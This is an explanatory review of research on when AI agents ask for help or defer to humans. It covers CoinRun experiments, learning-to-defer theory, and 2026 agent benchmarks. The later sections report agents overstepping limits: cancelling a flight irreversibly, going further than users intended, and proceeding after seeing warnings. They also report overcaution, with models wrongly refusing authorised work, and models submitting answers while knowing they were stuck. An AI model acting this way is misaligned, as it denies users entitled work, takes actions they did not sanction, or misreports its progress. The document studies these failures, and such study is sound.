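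Across 1,000 CoinRun levels, the agent earned more reward with each of the five rules for when to ask than it did by never asking, even when it asked rarely. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when it met the coin. The mentor can send the agent back in CoinRun, but if missing the coin had been fatal, most of those questions would have come too late.

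The team then tried an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal inputs look like and flags the rest. It did better than the signs of doubt when it used the agent's internal representation of the screen, but only barely better when it used the raw image. Neither version beat an agent that asked for help equally often but at random times. Random asking also clearly outperformed the signs of doubt, probably because it sometimes brought in the mentor before the mistake.

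To find out what a good rule would look like, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks to decide when to ask, using the test levels themselves, which would rarely be possible in practice. The network given the image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network given only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. They concluded that the agent's network probably did not represent the coin, because the agent had always been able to earn reward without detecting it.

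This is a problem for any theorem that relies on distance. If the network's representation leaves out the coin, screens with and without a coin in the middle can be almost the same distance from everything in memory, even though the mentor would act differently on them. Local generalization then fails, and a threshold on that distance cannot fix it.

### Comparing rules for yielding control

CoinRun is a single game, but *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. It evaluated more than 2,600 policies for yielding control to a mentor. Each agent had mastered an easier or different version of its task and first had access to its mentor during the test. The score subtracted a penalty for every step under the mentor's control and was averaged over a range of penalty sizes.

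Choosing a threshold for asking for help is hard when neither the mentor nor the test is available beforehand. Danesh and colleagues simulated both by training a deliberately weak agent on a fraction of the training tasks and using the fully trained agent as its mentor. They then chose the threshold that worked best for this pair.

No method performed best in more than three of the 19 environments. In several of them, asking for help at random, at a frequency chosen in the simulation, beat more elaborate rules. Rules based on the agent's own action scores significantly outperformed the anomaly detector in 10 environments, but the detector did better in CoinRun, so neither is a dependable sign of ignorance across tasks.

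Choosing the threshold in the real test instead of the simulation improved performance very little in most environments. Replacing the candidate rules with networks trained on the test itself improved it substantially in 10 of the 19. Better thresholds would therefore not have helped much, because the simple rules lacked a good way to decide when to ask. However, the study measured average reward, and a rule that does well on average may still fail to ask at the one step where asking would prevent a disaster.

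### Deferring to someone known to do better

In another line of research, called learning to defer, the system learns from data when its mentor does better than it does. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, describe the usual setup. A predictor gives an answer, and a separate program, the rejector, decides whether to use that answer or call the mentor. For an input x with correct answer y, the system pays

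- l(y, h(x)), the loss from the predictor's answer h(x), if it does not defer;
- c(x, y, e), the cost of calling mentor e, if it does. This can include the mentor's own errors.

The best rejector defers whenever the network's expected loss is larger than the expected loss from deferring. Suppose a network misreads 20% of blurred X-rays and a doctor misreads 5%. If an error counts as a loss of 100 and the doctor's time as a loss of 3, the expected loss is 20 for the network and 8 for the doctor, so the system should defer. If the doctor misread 30% of them, the expected loss from deferring would be 33, and the system should keep the case even though the network is uncertain.

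Here the system defers because it has extensive data, including how often each party is wrong on blurred images. If the hospital installs a new kind of scanner, no such data exist for its images. The cautious agents in the earlier theorems would ask for help because the images are unfamiliar, but a rejector will not reliably defer unless its training happens to carry over. Its guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as its training data. It also has to learn from examples of the predictor's errors, and there are none for a catastrophe that has never happened.

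Rayan and Tewari let a system defer part of a long answer to a mentor. They tested two types of rejector, the component that decides what to defer. One can hand over single words or other small pieces, and the predictor continues from what the mentor supplied. The other chooses a single point after which the mentor finishes the answer. On summarizing news and planning a short tour through many cities, both gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than deferring entire answers.

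A language model can also try to estimate its own chance of error without a trained rejector. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes the choice as weighing the cost of an error against the cost of human labour. If an error costs 100 and a check costs 5, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 5%. An agent that believes its chance of error is 2% when it is 20% will go ahead and lose 20 on average. The study found wide differences between models. Overconfident ones acted on predictions they should have handed over, and underconfident ones handed over decisions they could have made.

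*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves a regret bound for a weaker model that repeatedly updates its estimated chance of success and calls a stronger model when doing so looks worthwhile. The bound depends on how accurate the estimate is. In simulations, the method failed when the estimates were inaccurate, and the paper leaves open whether the signals from current language models are accurate enough.

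### Whether language models ask before they act

Language-model agents now send emails, delete files and change code for their users, and in 2026 several teams measured how often these agents stop to ask questions. Some of these questions are requests for permission, which an agent may need even when it knows every fact.

In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios and asked whether they would take a proposed action, ask first or refuse. Three computer-science students judged the same scenarios. Depending on the model, the models went ahead in 20% to 59% of trials where most of the students would not have acted, and held back in 19% to 29% of trials where most would have. These are not exact error rates, because the students often disagreed. Making an action irreversible, for example by deleting a file permanently instead of moving it to the trash, reduced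 how often the models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points.

On 48 of the scenarios, Pochampally had the models do the work themselves, with simulated tools and an explicit way to ask. All ten asked less often than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Models were much better at following a written rule about whether to ask than at recognising when they should ask. The three tested with such a rule followed it correctly at least 97% of the time.

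Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, found mostly the opposite error, too much caution. Their 106 workplace scenarios included cases that looked like a known disaster but came with evidence that the action was authorised and safe. Across 30 models and settings, the models wrongly held back acceptable work 28.1% of the time and wrongly allowed unsafe work 1.0% of the time. All 30 stopped an agent from sending 12,400 debt notices based on an unlawful calculation, but only six let an agent send one notice whose legal basis had been properly checked. These models were also judging a proposed action, which Pochampally found makes models more cautious than they are in practice.

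Tests in which agents use tools give less reassuring results. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing fact or conflicting evidence, that makes it wrong to proceed with one of them. Seventeen models acted correctly on 80.6% of the ordinary tasks but held back correctly on only 59.1% of those where proceeding was wrong. The failures included runs that stopped without explanation, which did no harm but left the user uninformed. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

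Some agents noticed the problem only after an irreversible step. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Agents were no more cautious on tasks that changed something, such as sending an email. They held back correctly on 58.5% of these tasks and 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. When a problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the warning in a tool's output. Better detection of unfamiliar situations would not have been enough in those cases, because the agent had the evidence and went ahead.

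Other studies point the same way:

- *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents incomplete instructions for operating computer systems. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than the user intended.
- *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran 100 sessions per model on incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came, on average, after 43% and 50% of their actions.
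- *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the description of the task with a row of x's partway through the work. GPT-5.6 Sol could ask what the task was, but it took an ordinary action in 81.3% of responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a science game and 94.6% in an online shop.

The last result is the clearest case of an agent failing to recognise what it didn't know. The agent could often guess a plausible next step from what it had already done, but it no longer had any statement of what the user wanted.

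### Training a model to ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents ask enough questions and whether those questions are useful. They took 300 database and software tasks and added three to five gaps to each, such as a missing value or two conflicting requirements. A simulated colleague supplied the missing information only when the agent asked about one of the gaps. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work.

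| Model | Database gaps resolved by asking | Useful database questions | Software gaps resolved by asking | Useful software questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the information at the start, compared with 39.3% when it had to ask. It sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

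The team trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, by giving it 0.3 for each question about a real gap in its information, subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and adding a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about recognising missing information.

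This reward requires people to know where the gaps are, which they do because they put them there. The model can also safely miss thousands of gaps while it learns, since each miss only lowers its score.
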